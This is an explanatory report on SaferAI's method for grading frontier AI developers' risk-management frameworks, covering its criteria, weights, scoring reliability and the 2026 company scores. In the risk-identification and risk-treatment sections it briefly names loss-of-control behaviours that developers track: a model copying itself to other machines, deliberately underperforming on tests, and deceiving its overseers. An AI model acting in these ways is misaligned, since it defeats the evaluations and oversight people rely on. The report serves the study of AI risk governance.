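# SaferAI's method for grading the risk management of frontier AI developers

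## Where the standard comes from: risk management in other industries

SaferAI, a non-profit registered in Paris, grades AI developers on how mature their risk management is. Its founder, Siméon Campos, is also a technical expert at the standards bodies ISO/IEC and CEN-CENELEC, and its staff evaluate models and publish research on estimating AI risks. The grades cover "frontier" developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models. SaferAI bases each grade on the company's safety framework, a published policy on how the company will identify, measure and limit severe risks from its models.

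Companies began voluntarily publishing frontier AI safety policies in September 2023, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic called its policy a Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI called its policy a Preparedness Framework. The practice spread after May 2024, when sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. According to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), each company agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025, and to explain in it when a severe risk would be "deemed intolerable". If a company could not keep risk below that level, it would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all". Four more companies signed later, and by March 2025 METR counted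 twelve published frameworks.

Two legal regimes now rely on these frameworks. The European Commission states that providers of the most advanced models can comply with the EU's AI Act by following the Safety and Security chapter of its Code of Practice, which commits them to adopting such a framework. California's SB 53, in effect since 1 January 2026, requires large developers to write, implement and publish one. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, credits SB 53 with inspiring similar rules in New York and Illinois.

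Safety frameworks range from a page of intentions to a detailed procedure, so comparing companies requires a scale. SaferAI's scale is a maturity model, a tool that places an organisation between rudimentary and fully developed practice. In *Evolving AI Risk Management*, Dotan, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues (2024) trace the use of maturity models in technology management to the 1980s and liken their stages to crawling, walking and running. Well-known examples cover software development and cybersecurity. A maturity model describes what an organisation does to manage risk, not how many accidents it has had.

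Dotan and colleagues also report the common criticisms that maturity models oversimplify and that their designers often have little evidence that the stages match how organisations really improve. They add their own concern that when designers invent their own categories, outsiders cannot easily relate the results to any recognised standard, and the designers decide what counts as good governance. SaferAI addresses this concern by taking its standard largely from industries with decades of practice, so its grades depend partly on how well it borrowed from them.

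### What the Campos framework borrows

In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (February 2025), Campos, Papadatos and colleagues set out the standard that SaferAI later turned into the 65 criteria of its current grade. They had found that the early safety frameworks generally ignored the risk management literature and departed from its norms without saying why. No developer stated a well-defined risk tolerance, the most risk it would accept. The frameworks also had no quantitative or even semi-quantitative risk estimates, and no systematic search for risks that nobody had yet thought of.

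For the overall shape of their remedy, Campos and colleagues turned to a 2005 review by Raz and Hillson, who compared risk management standards and found five steps common to most industries:

1. Planning: set the context, the acceptable level of risk and who is responsible for what.
2. Identification: find the risks and their sources.
3. Analysis: estimate how probable and how serious each one is.
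4. Treatment: choose and carry out countermeasures.
5. Control and monitoring: watch whether the risks change and whether the countermeasures work.

The Campos framework rearranges these into four dimensions. Risk identification is unchanged. Risk analysis and evaluation now includes setting acceptable levels of risk, because the right unit depends on the danger, such as money for cyberattacks or casualties for biological weapons. Risk treatment now includes monitoring. Risk governance, which Raz and Hillson placed under planning, becomes a separate dimension. Campos and colleagues justify separating governance on the grounds that AI lacks regulation and its risk management practices are new. They follow the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards agency, in making this change.

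Risk modelling means setting out, step by step, how an AI model could lead to harm. Its precedent is the probabilistic risk assessment of nuclear plants, in which engineers combine two kinds of diagram. An event tree starts from a mishap, such as a loss of coolant, and branches at each safety system according to whether the system works or fails. A fault tree starts from a disaster, such as damage to the reactor core, and works backward to the combinations of broken parts and human errors that could cause it. Analysts then attach a probability to each branch. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a pipe bursts once in 100 years and that two independent safeguards each fail one time in 100. A burst in which both safeguards fail would then occur once in a million years. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) dates the first large-scale use of the method to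 the US Reactor Safety Study of 1975. Campos and colleagues want AI developers to break routes to harm into measurable steps in the same way, such as a language model helping a criminal group to find software vulnerabilities.

Aviation provides the model for a risk tolerance. The US Federal Aviation Administration requires that failures which would prevent continued safe flight and landing occur less than once per billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years of continuous flight. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reports that British nuclear regulation treats a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable.

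In both industries a public authority chose the figure. Campos and colleagues think regulators should do the same for AI, through a democratically legitimate process. Until that happens, they leave the choice to each developer, who should consult the public, write the number down and justify any significant departure from the norms of other industries. This is weaker than having a public authority set the limit, because the company that profits from a risk also decides how much of it to allow.

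The governance part of the standard comes mostly from finance and listed companies. A risk owner is a senior manager responsible for one particular risk. A chief risk officer advises and challenges these managers but makes no risk decisions, and so doesn't face the same deadlines. A committee of the board oversees both. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires listed US companies to have audit committees, and financial firms often have a separate risk committee as well. Internal auditors may investigate any process in the company, and they report to the board's audit committee, not to the managers they examine. Listed companies also disclose the risks they themselves face. Campos and colleagues extend this duty for AI developers, who should also disclose the risks their products pose to society.

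One part of the borrowed scheme did not fit AI. An aircraft endangers people once it flies, but an AI model could cause harm during training, for instance if its developers lost control of it. Campos and colleagues therefore want developers to monitor risk throughout training and to do most of the preparatory work before the final training run begins. Preparing early also means that nobody has to settle the safety requirements in the weeks before a release date.

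### From a risk tolerance to a decision to pause

A developer who follows the Campos framework begins by setting a risk tolerance, preferably as a probability and a severity per unit of time, such as less than a given chance per year of a given sum in economic damage. When severity is hard to measure, the developer can set a probability for a described event instead, such as at most a 10% chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. The developer can treat the tolerance as a budget and divide it among capabilities. A company that concentrates on coding skill would allot a larger share to AI-assisted cyberattacks, leaving less for other dangers.

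Engineers cannot test a model against a yearly probability of damage, so the developer next translates the tolerance into things they can measure. Key risk indicators (KRIs) are signs of how high the risk is. The most important are scores on tests of dangerous skills, but a developer should also watch outside signs such as a rise in the use of language models for cybercrime. Key control indicators (KCIs) are signs of how well safeguards work. Some concern containment, such as how hard it would be to steal the model, and others concern deployment, such as how many times a month users trick the model into ignoring its restrictions.

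Another group of KCIs applies when a model is so capable that its developer can no longer argue it lacks the skills to do harm. The developer then needs positive evidence of safety from what Campos and colleagues call assurance processes, such as reverse-engineering enough of the network to detect deception. They note that, as of early 2025, nobody had demonstrated such a process with strong guarantees for a large language model.

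The developer sets KRI and KCI thresholds in pairs. If a model reaches the KRI threshold, the developer must meet the matching KCI threshold. If the developer cannot, it must pause development until it can.

Campos and colleagues give a fictional example of a paired KRI and KCI threshold. The KRI threshold is a score of 60% on Cybench, a benchmark of hacking tasks. Once a model reaches it, the developer must maintain the KCI threshold, which is security level 3, a grade of protection against theft of the model. This is meant to keep the risk of $500 million in economic damage below the tolerance of 1% a year.

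R(k, c) is the yearly probability of $500 million in damage when a model has capability k and its developer maintains controls c. R rises with k and falls with c. A tolerance T requires R(k, c) ≤ T, so any two of k, c and T determine the third.

- With T at 1% and k at 60%, there is a weakest acceptable level of control, which in the example is level 3.
- With T at 1% and c at level 3, there is a highest acceptable capability, a Cybench score of 60%.
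- With k at 60% and c at level 3, R(k, c) is the risk the developer has accepted, whether or not anyone has calculated it.

A company that kept the 60% trigger but settled for level 2 would thus raise its tolerance above 1% without announcing it. In practice, few safeguards exist against the gravest harms, so the level of control is often fixed and a developer can mainly vary capability, which is why the rule ends in a pause.

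All of this requires knowing R. To estimate it, Campos and colleagues suggest a Delphi survey, in which experts give estimates over several rounds and revise them after seeing the group's answers. The experts might say which hacking tasks a model would have to complete before it raised a criminal group's chance of getting malware into an S&P 500 company by 10 percentage points. Those tasks would then form a test whose score relates to real-world risk. Campos and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote to the Cybench example that such links between capability and risk remain hard to establish. In the paper's conclusion, they add that present methods cannot rigorously show that a KCI threshold keeps risk below the tolerance.

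### The dispute over quantification

The main objection starts from that admission. Airlines and regulators have long accident records and settled methods, which AI lacks, so a figure such as "1% a year" may seem more authoritative than the knowledge behind it justifies. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung considered this problem in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), before the Campos framework appeared. They judged thresholds stated as levels of risk more principled than thresholds stated as capabilities, but harder to evaluate reliably. They advised companies to define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions.

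The two positions are closer than they look. A KRI threshold is usually a capability threshold, and both groups want it to be based on a statement of acceptable risk. They disagree about how firmly risk estimates should bind the developer while the methods for producing them are still crude.

SaferAI replies that a company that publishes no risk tolerance has still chosen one. When it declares certain safeguards sufficient for a certain level of capability, it has judged how likely a disaster remains and accepted that likelihood. If the judgement stays private, outsiders cannot contest it. This follows from the relation between k, c and R and is a good argument for disclosure, though it does not show that a published estimate would be accurate.

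Ziosi and colleagues note that many developers now assess marginal risk, meaning the risk a model adds to a baseline such as a competitor's model or the company's own previous one. This practice strengthens the case for an absolute figure, because if every company measures itself against the latest release, total risk can climb steadily while each step looks small.

SaferAI cites the history of nuclear power to address doubts about the accuracy of risk estimates. The first probabilistic estimates for reactors were poor, but making them pushed experts to publish their methods and accept outside criticism, which improved understanding of how reactors fail. This precedent is better evidence for the value of scrutiny than for the accuracy of AI risk estimates. Nuclear analysts could specify most failures in advance and split them into events they could observe. Jackson and colleagues write that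 the same is not true of general-purpose AI systems in open-ended environments.

SaferAI has since tried to produce real estimates for one kind of harm. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett et al., 2025) starts from a scenario and estimates its risk when little or no AI is used. Experts then judge how far a model with a given test score would change each element of the scenario, such as the number of attackers, the success rate of each step or the damage done. A computer draws many random combinations of these estimates to produce a range for the yearly harm. A companion report, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Barrett, Murray et al., 2025), applies the method to cyberattacks, with Cybench and a second benchmark, BountyBench, as KRIs. Nine cybersecurity experts took part in the Delphi study. Language models playing the part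 of experts supplied further estimates, which one human expert checked for implausible values. This work is a researched counterpart to the fictional Cybench rule, but it depends heavily on the judgement of a few people.

Two papers from 2026 assess how far such work has come. SaferAI staff co-wrote both, so the papers are poor evidence that quantification works, though what they say about its limits is fairly credible. Ziosi and colleagues say risk modelling for frontier AI is at an early stage and warn that falsely precise scores can hide uncertainty. Some harms, such as discrimination, are difficult to express as estimates, and there are no relevant historical data for loss of control.

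Jackson and colleagues, who drew on a workshop with 22 experts, describe the practical difficulties of modelling AI risk. An insurer can check a model of flood risk against flood records, but the catastrophes that AI risk models describe have not happened. Most current risk models also treat their parameters as independent, although a system that is good at writing malware is probably good at evading detection too. Correcting for this is laborious because the number of pairs grows quickly, from ten with five parameters to forty-five with ten. Partial checks identified at the workshop include testing how much a result moves when one input changes, and comparing a single step of the model with a controlled trial that measures how much AI helps novice hackers. Jackson and colleagues find no consensus on what counts as the "state of the art" in risk modelling that the EU Code of Practice calls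 for.

Their most awkward finding for the Campos framework is that a risk model includes only the scenarios its builders selected, so its total may be no more than a lower bound. Low estimates can still help a developer decide which safeguard to strengthen first. But Campos and colleagues want to use the estimates to show that risk lies below a tolerance, which requires an upper bound. A company can state a tolerance without accident data, because doing so is a decision about how much risk to accept. A grader can reasonably mark a developer down for leaving the figure out, but nobody, including SaferAI, can yet prove that a developer's safeguards meet it.

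## How a company's document becomes a percentage

SaferAI's current edition scores twelve companies on 65 criteria, for a total of 780 scores. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) describe the procedure in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* and publish the results, which they updated in March 2026. They read only the safety frameworks, a little over 100 pages in all, and wrote more than 100,000 words giving their reasons and suggestions.

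One researcher gives the initial scores for risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, and risk treatment, and a second does so for risk governance. Two more then check that the reasons for every score are sound and that the scorers have treated all twelve companies alike. If a company revises its framework during the assessment, the team rescores the affected criteria and rechecks the other companies.

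### From a quotation to a score

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from May 2025, shows how this works for one criterion, whether independent third parties validate the company's risk models.

Each criterion has a checklist. Under this one, independent outsiders with relevant expertise should review the final risk models, and they must be accountable for their opinions. A company that uses no outside reviewers should explain why.

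The scorer next looks for supporting passages. Anthropic's plans for security audits contain the sentence "We expect this to include independent validation of threat modeling", which earned a score of 50%. The written reason is that "we expect" is weak language and that Anthropic does not describe the third parties' expertise. The suggested improvement is to have outsiders validate Anthropic's models of how AI could cause harm, as well as its security programme. When scorers find no relevant passage, they record that, and the score is usually 0%.

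The scale has seven steps:

| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0% | The framework does not mention the subject |
| 10% | A minimal reference with almost no detail |
| 25% | Partly addressed, with sparse and undeveloped detail |
| 50% | A structured approach with important gaps |
| 75% | Substantial detail with minor gaps |
| 90% | Comprehensive detail, including unusual cases |
| 100% | The highest possible standard in every respect |

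The steps are smaller at the ends of the scale because Stelling and colleagues think it takes more precision to separate a missing practice from a barely mentioned one than to separate two middling descriptions. The drawback is that scorers have no scores to choose from between 25% and 50%, or between 50% and 75%, where many of the closest decisions fall.

Throughout the grading, a company that writes "we may consider" a measure scores lower than one that writes "we will" take it, because outsiders can't hold a company to something it only might do. Stelling and colleagues give this as one reason why Google DeepMind (20%) scored just below Meta (21%), citing DeepMind's phrase "may be updated if deemed necessary". On some criteria, a company can make up for loose wording by letting third parties audit what it does. Otherwise, loose wording lowers the score whether the company is avoiding a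 promise or doesn't yet know what it should promise.

### How 65 scores become one

SaferAI groups the criteria into topics, some of which have subtopics, and takes a weighted average at each level until it reaches the four dimensions. Each dimension counts for a quarter of the grade.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that publishes an AI Safety Index of its own, printed SaferAI's July 2025 scores together with their weights, so the calculation is easy to follow. Anthropic's score for risk identification came about like this:

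1. **Risk modelling methodology.** Anthropic scored 50% for defining its method precisely (weight 70%). It scored 10% for feeding the results of red teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour, back into its risk models (15%), and 25% for giving priority to severe and probable risks (15%). The result is 0.7 × 50 + 0.15 × 10 + 0.15 × 25 ≈ 40%.
2. **Risk modelling as a whole.** Anthropic scored 50% for having and publishing risk models (weight 40%), 40% for methodology (40%) and 25% for third-party validation (20%). The result is 0.4 × 50 + 0.4 × 40 + 0.2 × 25 = 41%.
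3. **The dimension.** Anthropic scored 30% for covering known risks (weight 40%), 0% for searching for unknown ones (20%) and 41% for risk modelling (40%). The result is 0.4 × 30 + 0.2 × 0 + 0.4 × 41 ≈ 28%.

Risk identification therefore contributed 7 percentage points to Anthropic's overall grade.

Multiplying the weights down the hierarchy gives each criterion's share of the final grade. Third-party validation of risk models counts for 0.2 × 0.4 × 0.25, or 2%. If Anthropic had improved its March 2026 score on this criterion from 50% to 100%, its overall grade would have risen by one percentage point.

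The two heaviest criteria, which assess how well a company covers the known risks and how well it justifies leaving any out, each count for 5% of the grade. The lightest, a promise not to interfere with outside evaluators' reports, counts for about 0.19%. Part of this difference arises because each dimension counts for a quarter of the grade, even though risk identification has nine criteria and risk treatment has 21.

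SaferAI gives companies two ways to earn credit for their protections against model theft and their safeguards against misuse of a deployed model. A company can present its own evidence that these measures are adequate, or it can have a third party verify them. If the score for third-party verification is higher than the average of the other scores, it replaces that average. The rule is meant to give full credit to a company that does little testing of its own but relies on rigorous outsiders. In March 2026 it made no difference, because none of the twelve companies scored higher on third-party verification.

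SaferAI has also summed up its grades in words. The first edition used a scale of 0 to 5 and labels such as "very weak", "weak" and "moderate", as Chow reported in *Some Top AI Labs Have 'Very Weak' Risk Management, Study Finds*. A company needed more than 4 out of 5 to count as "strong", according to SaferAI's post *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management*. SaferAI still used these labels in July 2025, when it rated no company better than "weak", although the highest score, Anthropic's, was 35%. Stelling and colleagues do not give labels or cut-offs for their percentages, so readers can't tell what percentage a company would need to rate better than "weak".

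### How much the weights matter

SaferAI sets the weights by its own judgment of each criterion's importance. Anyone can test how much the weights affect the ranking by recombining the March 2026 dimension scores. The right-hand column below is one such recalculation, not a SaferAI result. It averages the three dimensions other than governance.

| Company | Overall grade | Without governance |
|---|---|---|
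| Anthropic | 34% | 29% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 33% |
| G42 | 24% | 20% |
| Meta | 21% | 23% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 23% |

Without the governance dimension, OpenAI overtakes Anthropic for the lead, and G42, an AI company from Abu Dhabi, drops from third place to fifth. Reducing governance's weight is enough to reverse the top two. If the other three dimensions share the remaining weight equally, Anthropic stays ahead only while governance counts for more than about 19% of the grade. G42 keeps third place until governance falls below about 14%.

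Both versions score Anthropic and OpenAI well above Meta and Google DeepMind. That gap is much more reliable than the order within each pair, which depends on choices that other careful graders might make differently.

G42's position should be interpreted with care because SaferAI contributed to writing the company's framework. Stelling and colleagues disclose this, and the published scores show no sign of favouritism. Still, a framework written with the grader's help is likely to match the grader's checklist better than one written without it.

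### Judgement in the scores

The percentages arguably look more exact than the judgements behind them. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that scoring is partly subjective. The boundary between "partially addressed" and "moderately addressed" isn't always sharp, and reasonable people could disagree about whether an ambiguous passage satisfies a checklist. They say that several researchers reviewed every score until few disagreements remained, and they publish the quotation and reasoning behind each score so readers can reach their own conclusions.

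Publication is the stronger part of this reply because it lets outsiders find specific things to dispute, such as Google DeepMind's score of 10% on the criterion about leaving risks out. Under the checklist, a company can satisfy this criterion either by justifying its omissions or by covering all the main risks and breaking "loss of control" down into more specific dangers. Stelling and colleagues write that DeepMind is the only company to cover all the suggested risk areas, and they praise it for breaking down loss of control. The scorers may have found the breakdown too thin, but on a literal reading DeepMind seems to qualify. A score of 75% would have added about three points to its overall grade and put it ahead of Meta.

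The published scores also contain at least one arithmetic error. Naver, a South Korean internet company, scored 10%, 0% and 0% on the three criteria for key risk indicators, but the published average is 15%, which is impossible because a weighted average can't be higher than its highest component. The error adds only about half a percentage point to Naver's overall grade, and readers can detect it only because the component scores are public.

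SaferAI's published reasons justify its scores better than they justify its weights. For example, a reader can see why Anthropic received 50% for third-party validation, but not why that criterion counts for 2% of the grade instead of 4%.

Internal review is also weaker evidence than independent scoring. The reviewers started from a colleague's scores, which may have drawn their own judgements toward them. Having one person score a whole dimension helps keep the comparison between companies fair, since a lenient scorer is lenient to all of them. It makes comparisons between dimensions less reliable, because a different person gave the initial governance scores. A generous governance scorer would also be most helpful to companies that describe their governance at length.

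Researchers usually measure this kind of reliability by having two people score the same material separately and calculating how often they agree. Stelling and colleagues do not report an agreement rate, and no outside group appears to have rescored the frameworks using SaferAI's criteria.

Comparing SaferAI's successive editions is a rough substitute. SaferAI graded Anthropic in July 2025 and again in March 2026, probably from the same text, since version 2.2 of the policy dates from May 2025 and version 3 from February 2026. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) gives the earlier governance scores. Across risk identification and governance, 27 of Anthropic's scores can be compared directly between the two editions. Ten of them changed, eight by 25 points. For instance, the score for third-party validation rose from 25% to 50%, and the score for publishing risk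 models fell from 50% to 25%.

The dimension totals hardly changed because the rises and falls in individual criteria mostly cancelled out. Risk identification went from 28% to 26% and governance from 48% to 49%. SaferAI may have revised its checklists or corrected earlier mistakes, so inconsistent grading may not explain all the changes. Still, they suggest that a company's score on a single criterion is much less reliable than its total for a dimension.

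Even the overall grades are too imprecise to separate Anthropic from OpenAI, so the two are better described as tied. A 25-point step on one of the two most heavily weighted criteria moves the overall grade by 1.25 points, more than the gap between the two companies.

### Presence and quality

The criteria reward a company for describing a process, whether or not the process is any good, and even perfectly consistent scoring wouldn't fix this. A company could define clear thresholds for dangerous capabilities but set them too high to catch a dangerous model before release. It could promise outside audits but hire auditors who lack expertise or independence. Stelling and colleagues give both examples and concede that their method can't detect such failings. They would need internal documents and evidence of how well the safeguards work in practice to do that.

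Many checklists require more than a promise. A company can't score above 50% for proving that its security measures are sufficient unless it gives evidence. Another criterion requires it to show through risk modelling that its paired thresholds keep risk below its tolerance, which would be hard to do honestly with badly chosen thresholds. But that criterion counts for only 3.25% of the grade, so a clearly written framework with poor thresholds could still score well compared with its peers.

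A high score establishes that a company has described its measures thoroughly and firmly, but the wording of the scale makes it easy to think the company has also carried them out. Stelling and colleagues define 90% as a case where "implementation appears complete, robust, and mature", although a scorer who reads only a policy can't observe its implementation. Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) accordingly says that 100% means a company has carried out its measures in exemplary fashion.

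*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) instead proposes seven broad criteria, each graded from A to F. One of them, robustness, concerns a quality of the whole framework rather than the presence of a particular practice. A grader using such a rubric can mark down a framework that contains all the expected parts but would not work, which is hard to do with a checklist.

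A broader rubric, such as the one Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung proposed, gives graders more discretion. Two graders can disagree about whether a framework is robust without being able to identify the passage they disagree about, and a company that receives a C doesn't learn which sentence to change. SaferAI chose narrow criteria for this reason, and it suggests an improvement with every score. Stelling and colleagues expect that a framework scoring highly on their 65 criteria would also do well on a broader rubric. Nobody can yet check this against grades from Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, because they proposed their rubric without applying it to any company.

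## What the four dimensions demand and how companies scored

In March 2026, SaferAI's grades ranged from 34% for Anthropic to 8% for Cohere, a Canadian company that builds language models for businesses. No company reached 50% in any dimension.

| Company | Risk identification | Risk analysis and evaluation | Risk treatment | Risk governance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
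| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| G42 | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 24% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 7% | 13% | 28% | 25% | 18% |
| Amazon | 11% | 16% | 23% | 21% | 18% |
| xAI | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 14% | 11% | 14% | 23% | 16% |
| Magic | 12% | 14% | 8% | 10% | 11% |
| Naver | 7% | 7% | 8% | 18% | 10% |
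| Cohere | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% | 8% |
| Median | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% | 18% |
| Peer ceiling | 47% | 39% | 54% | 75% | 54% |

The peer ceiling is the score of an imaginary company that matched the best score any of the twelve achieved on every criterion.

The grades apply to documents that were already several months old. Meta's safety framework dates from February 2025, OpenAI's from April, Anthropic's from May, xAI's from August and Google DeepMind's from September. Version 3 of Anthropic's policy came too late for this edition, and METR's *Published company policies* lists several other revisions since.

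Cohere came last, but only among companies that had published a framework for SaferAI to grade. Stelling and colleagues note that six companies that signed the Seoul commitments, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, had not published one. Alibaba and DeepSeek had neither signed the commitments nor published a framework.

### Risk identification

SaferAI first checks whether a company covers the dangers that researchers already discuss: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, manipulation, automated AI research and loss of control. Most companies cover two to four of these. OpenAI scores highest, at 63%, partly because it divides loss of control into narrower problems, such as a model copying itself to other machines or deliberately underperforming on tests.

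Companies rarely explain why they leave risks out. OpenAI and Meta both list conditions that a risk must meet before they track it, for example that it be plausible, measurable and severe, but neither shows which conditions the excluded risks fail to meet or how. Cohere says it excludes nuclear and radiological risks and self-replication because the studies are "limited in their methodological maturity and transparency". It scores only 10% because it doesn't say how it reached that judgement or what would change it.

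Meta scored highest on risk modelling, at 41%. It starts with outcomes it wants to prevent and works back to threat scenarios and the capabilities that would make them possible. The scenarios are specific enough to give evaluators something to test. One outcome is the fully automated takeover of a well-defended corporate network. In the matching scenario, a model breaks in, finds sensitive data and steals it or holds it to ransom, for much less than the same service costs on the black market. The capability to watch for is solving difficult hacking exercises as reliably as a professional. METR quotes one of Meta's biological scenarios, in which small groups with little or moderate skill can consistently carry out complex laboratory protocols.

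xAI comes second with 31%. It breaks the making of a biological or chemical weapon into steps and names outside organisations that helped, among them SecureBio and RAND. But neither xAI nor Meta attaches a probability and a severity to its scenarios, and nor does any other company. Cohere does rate harms from "low" to "very high", and NVIDIA multiplies likelihood, severity and observability, but both apply their ratings to general hazards and not to worked-out scenarios.

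SaferAI wants companies to look for unknown risks before release by having skilled people explore each model without a fixed list of dangers, and to state what expertise, time and access those people will have. It wants outsiders to do the same. Nine companies, including Meta, score 0% on this, and the other three score at most 10%. Amazon got its 10% for saying that its testers are "critical in surfacing early insights into emerging critical capabilities", which shows awareness of the idea but doesn't commit Amazon to it.

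Anthropic researchers described open-ended testing of this kind in 2022, so lack of a method doesn't explain these scores. In its first framework, OpenAI promised a "dedicated workstream" for new categories of risk, but the current version omits it.

However, Meta's zero depends partly on where SaferAI put its criteria. SaferAI separately scores how companies look for new risks after release, under risk treatment. Meta leads on this with 63%, because it plans workshops with experts and is willing to add "entirely new risk domains". It therefore has a process for new risks, but it hasn't committed to an open-ended search before releasing a model.

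### Risk analysis and evaluation

The scoring formula explains why every company scores below 25% on setting a risk tolerance. The definition of the tolerance counts for 80% of the score and the process for choosing it for 20%. The definition score averages three criteria: whether the company describes its tolerance in words, whether it adds probabilities, and whether it states both probability and severity as numbers. A company with a perfect verbal description, no probabilities and no public consultation would score 0.8 × (100 + 0 + 0) / 3, or about 27%.

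Meta scored highest, at 22%. It received 75% for describing the catastrophic outcomes it wants to prevent in each risk area, 10% for hoping to quantify risks in future, and 0% on setting a fully numerical tolerance.

Some companies quantify severity. OpenAI's threshold for severe harm includes "the death or grave injury of thousands of people", and xAI's is more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage from certain kinds of attack. Neither states what chance of such an event it would accept. Google DeepMind declines to set a tolerance for misaligned models, saying its thresholds for them are exploratory.

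The five criteria that require numbers for tolerances, key risk indicators (KRIs) or key control indicators (KCIs) together carry less than 9% of the total weight. A developer that refused to give any of these numbers because it thought any probability it published would be a guess could still score above 90%. That objection would therefore excuse only a small part of a company's low grade.

For KRIs, SaferAI looks for thresholds precise enough for a test result to settle whether a model has crossed them. Amazon's threshold for weapons is "material uplift" to someone without expertise. Amazon describes trials that could measure uplift by comparing people with and without the model, but never says how much would be material. OpenAI is more exact about AI that improves itself. Its threshold is a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months.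 Even so, the top score for numerical KRI thresholds is 25%, shared by Anthropic, OpenAI, Amazon and Magic, a start-up that builds coding models.

Companies with good KCIs for security often lack good KCIs for misuse. G42 scores 90% on security for describing how secure a model must be at each level of capability and against which attackers. OpenAI scores 10% because it doesn't say how much security is enough. But OpenAI has the highest score on misuse, 75%, because it sets separate aims for resisting jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its restrictions), monitoring use, and limiting sensitive access to vetted people. Meta scores 10% on misuse because it promises to reduce risk to "moderate levels" without defining them. No company commits to a measurable standard such as a jailbreak success rate below 1%.

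SaferAI also wants evidence that each pair of thresholds keeps risk below the tolerance, and no company scores above 50% on this. Anthropic and OpenAI lose credit for judging their safeguards partly by what competitors do. If a rival had already built an equally dangerous model without equivalent protection, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards", reasoning that its own contribution to the risk would be small. It says it would then acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, defends such flexibility, arguing that fixed thresholds could penalise careful companies. SaferAI's checklist rules out comparisons with competitors because the danger to the public is the same whatever competitors do.

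SaferAI looks for a firm commitment to stop whenever a company can't show that it meets the required KCI threshold, along with procedures for pausing and for withdrawing a model already in use. Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and xAI score 50% on this, and the other companies score 25% or less. METR finds conditions for halting development in eight frameworks and for halting deployment in nine.

The difference between 50% and a higher score lies in the wording. xAI "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if the risks are "material and unjustifiable", so xAI decides both whether the condition is met and whether to act. Meta promises to stop, but only if its model would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario. If a competitor's model could already do the same, Meta could argue that the condition no longer applied. Anthropic's 50% is out of date because version 3 of its policy dropped the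 commitment to pause unilaterally.

### Risk treatment

Companies are most specific about security. Amazon scores 74% for containment. It spends nearly three pages on the subject, names its encryption standards and describes using formal methods, which are mathematical techniques for checking that software behaves as intended. xAI, which writes that it has "implemented appropriate information security standards", scores 0%.

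On safeguards against misuse, nobody scores above 40%. Several companies describe their measures in detail for less capable models and become vague about more capable ones:

- Anthropic details its measures for AI Safety Level 2 (ASL-2), one of the tiers in its policy, but describes ASL-3 mostly through the results it should achieve.
- OpenAI lists possible safeguards for models with "High" capability and none for "Critical".
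- G42 defines measures for its first three levels but not for the fourth.

A developer can fairly reply that it doesn't yet know how to protect models that don't exist. That is a better defence for OpenAI's "Critical" level than for ASL-3, which Claude Opus 4 already required when Anthropic released it in 2025. Evidence that safeguards are sufficient is even scarcer. The highest score for proving that security measures are adequate is Amazon's 50%, and the highest for proving that misuse safeguards are adequate is 25%.

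Loss of control is the weakest area, with a median of 6% for assurance processes, the methods meant to give positive evidence that a highly capable model is safe. Google DeepMind says it is "actively researching approaches". Anthropic promises to make an affirmative case for safety but gives no road map for doing so. OpenAI lists properties a safe model should have, such as being unable to carry out tasks autonomously, which describes the goal more than how to reach it. xAI names loss of control as one of its two main categories of risk but scores 0% on all three criteria for assurance processes.

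These are open research problems, which explains much of the weakness, but a lack of planning also contributes. SaferAI doesn't require a company to have solved the problems. A developer could earn credit by admitting that its present methods fall short, naming the capability at which it will need better ones, and publishing technical milestones with estimated dates. It could also list the assumptions behind its approach, for instance that a model's written reasoning reflects how it actually reached its answer. No company scores above 25% for its plans.

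In monitoring, Anthropic received 100% for evaluation frequency, the only perfect score among all 780, because it schedules tests both by time elapsed and by growth in the computing power used for training. Naver, which has one of the lowest overall grades, scored 90% for testing every three months or whenever performance rises sixfold. OpenAI scored 0% on the same criterion but led with 90% on elicitation, the work of drawing out everything a model can do so that tests don't underestimate it.

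All twelve companies score 0% for promising that outside evaluators can write their reports without interference.

### Risk governance

Ten of the twelve companies score at least 50% for explaining how they decide whether to develop or release a model. They disclose much less about who can challenge those decisions.

The median score for having a dedicated risk executive is 0%. Anthropic scores 75% for its Responsible Scaling Officer, while Microsoft, G42 and Cohere each score 25% for loosely similar roles. Anthropic's role doesn't fully fit the standard, because the officer's duties include "approving relevant model training or deployment decisions", whereas a chief risk officer in the Campos framework only advises on such decisions. Microsoft scores highest on risk owners, at 75%, because it assigns authority over risks to named categories of senior executive.

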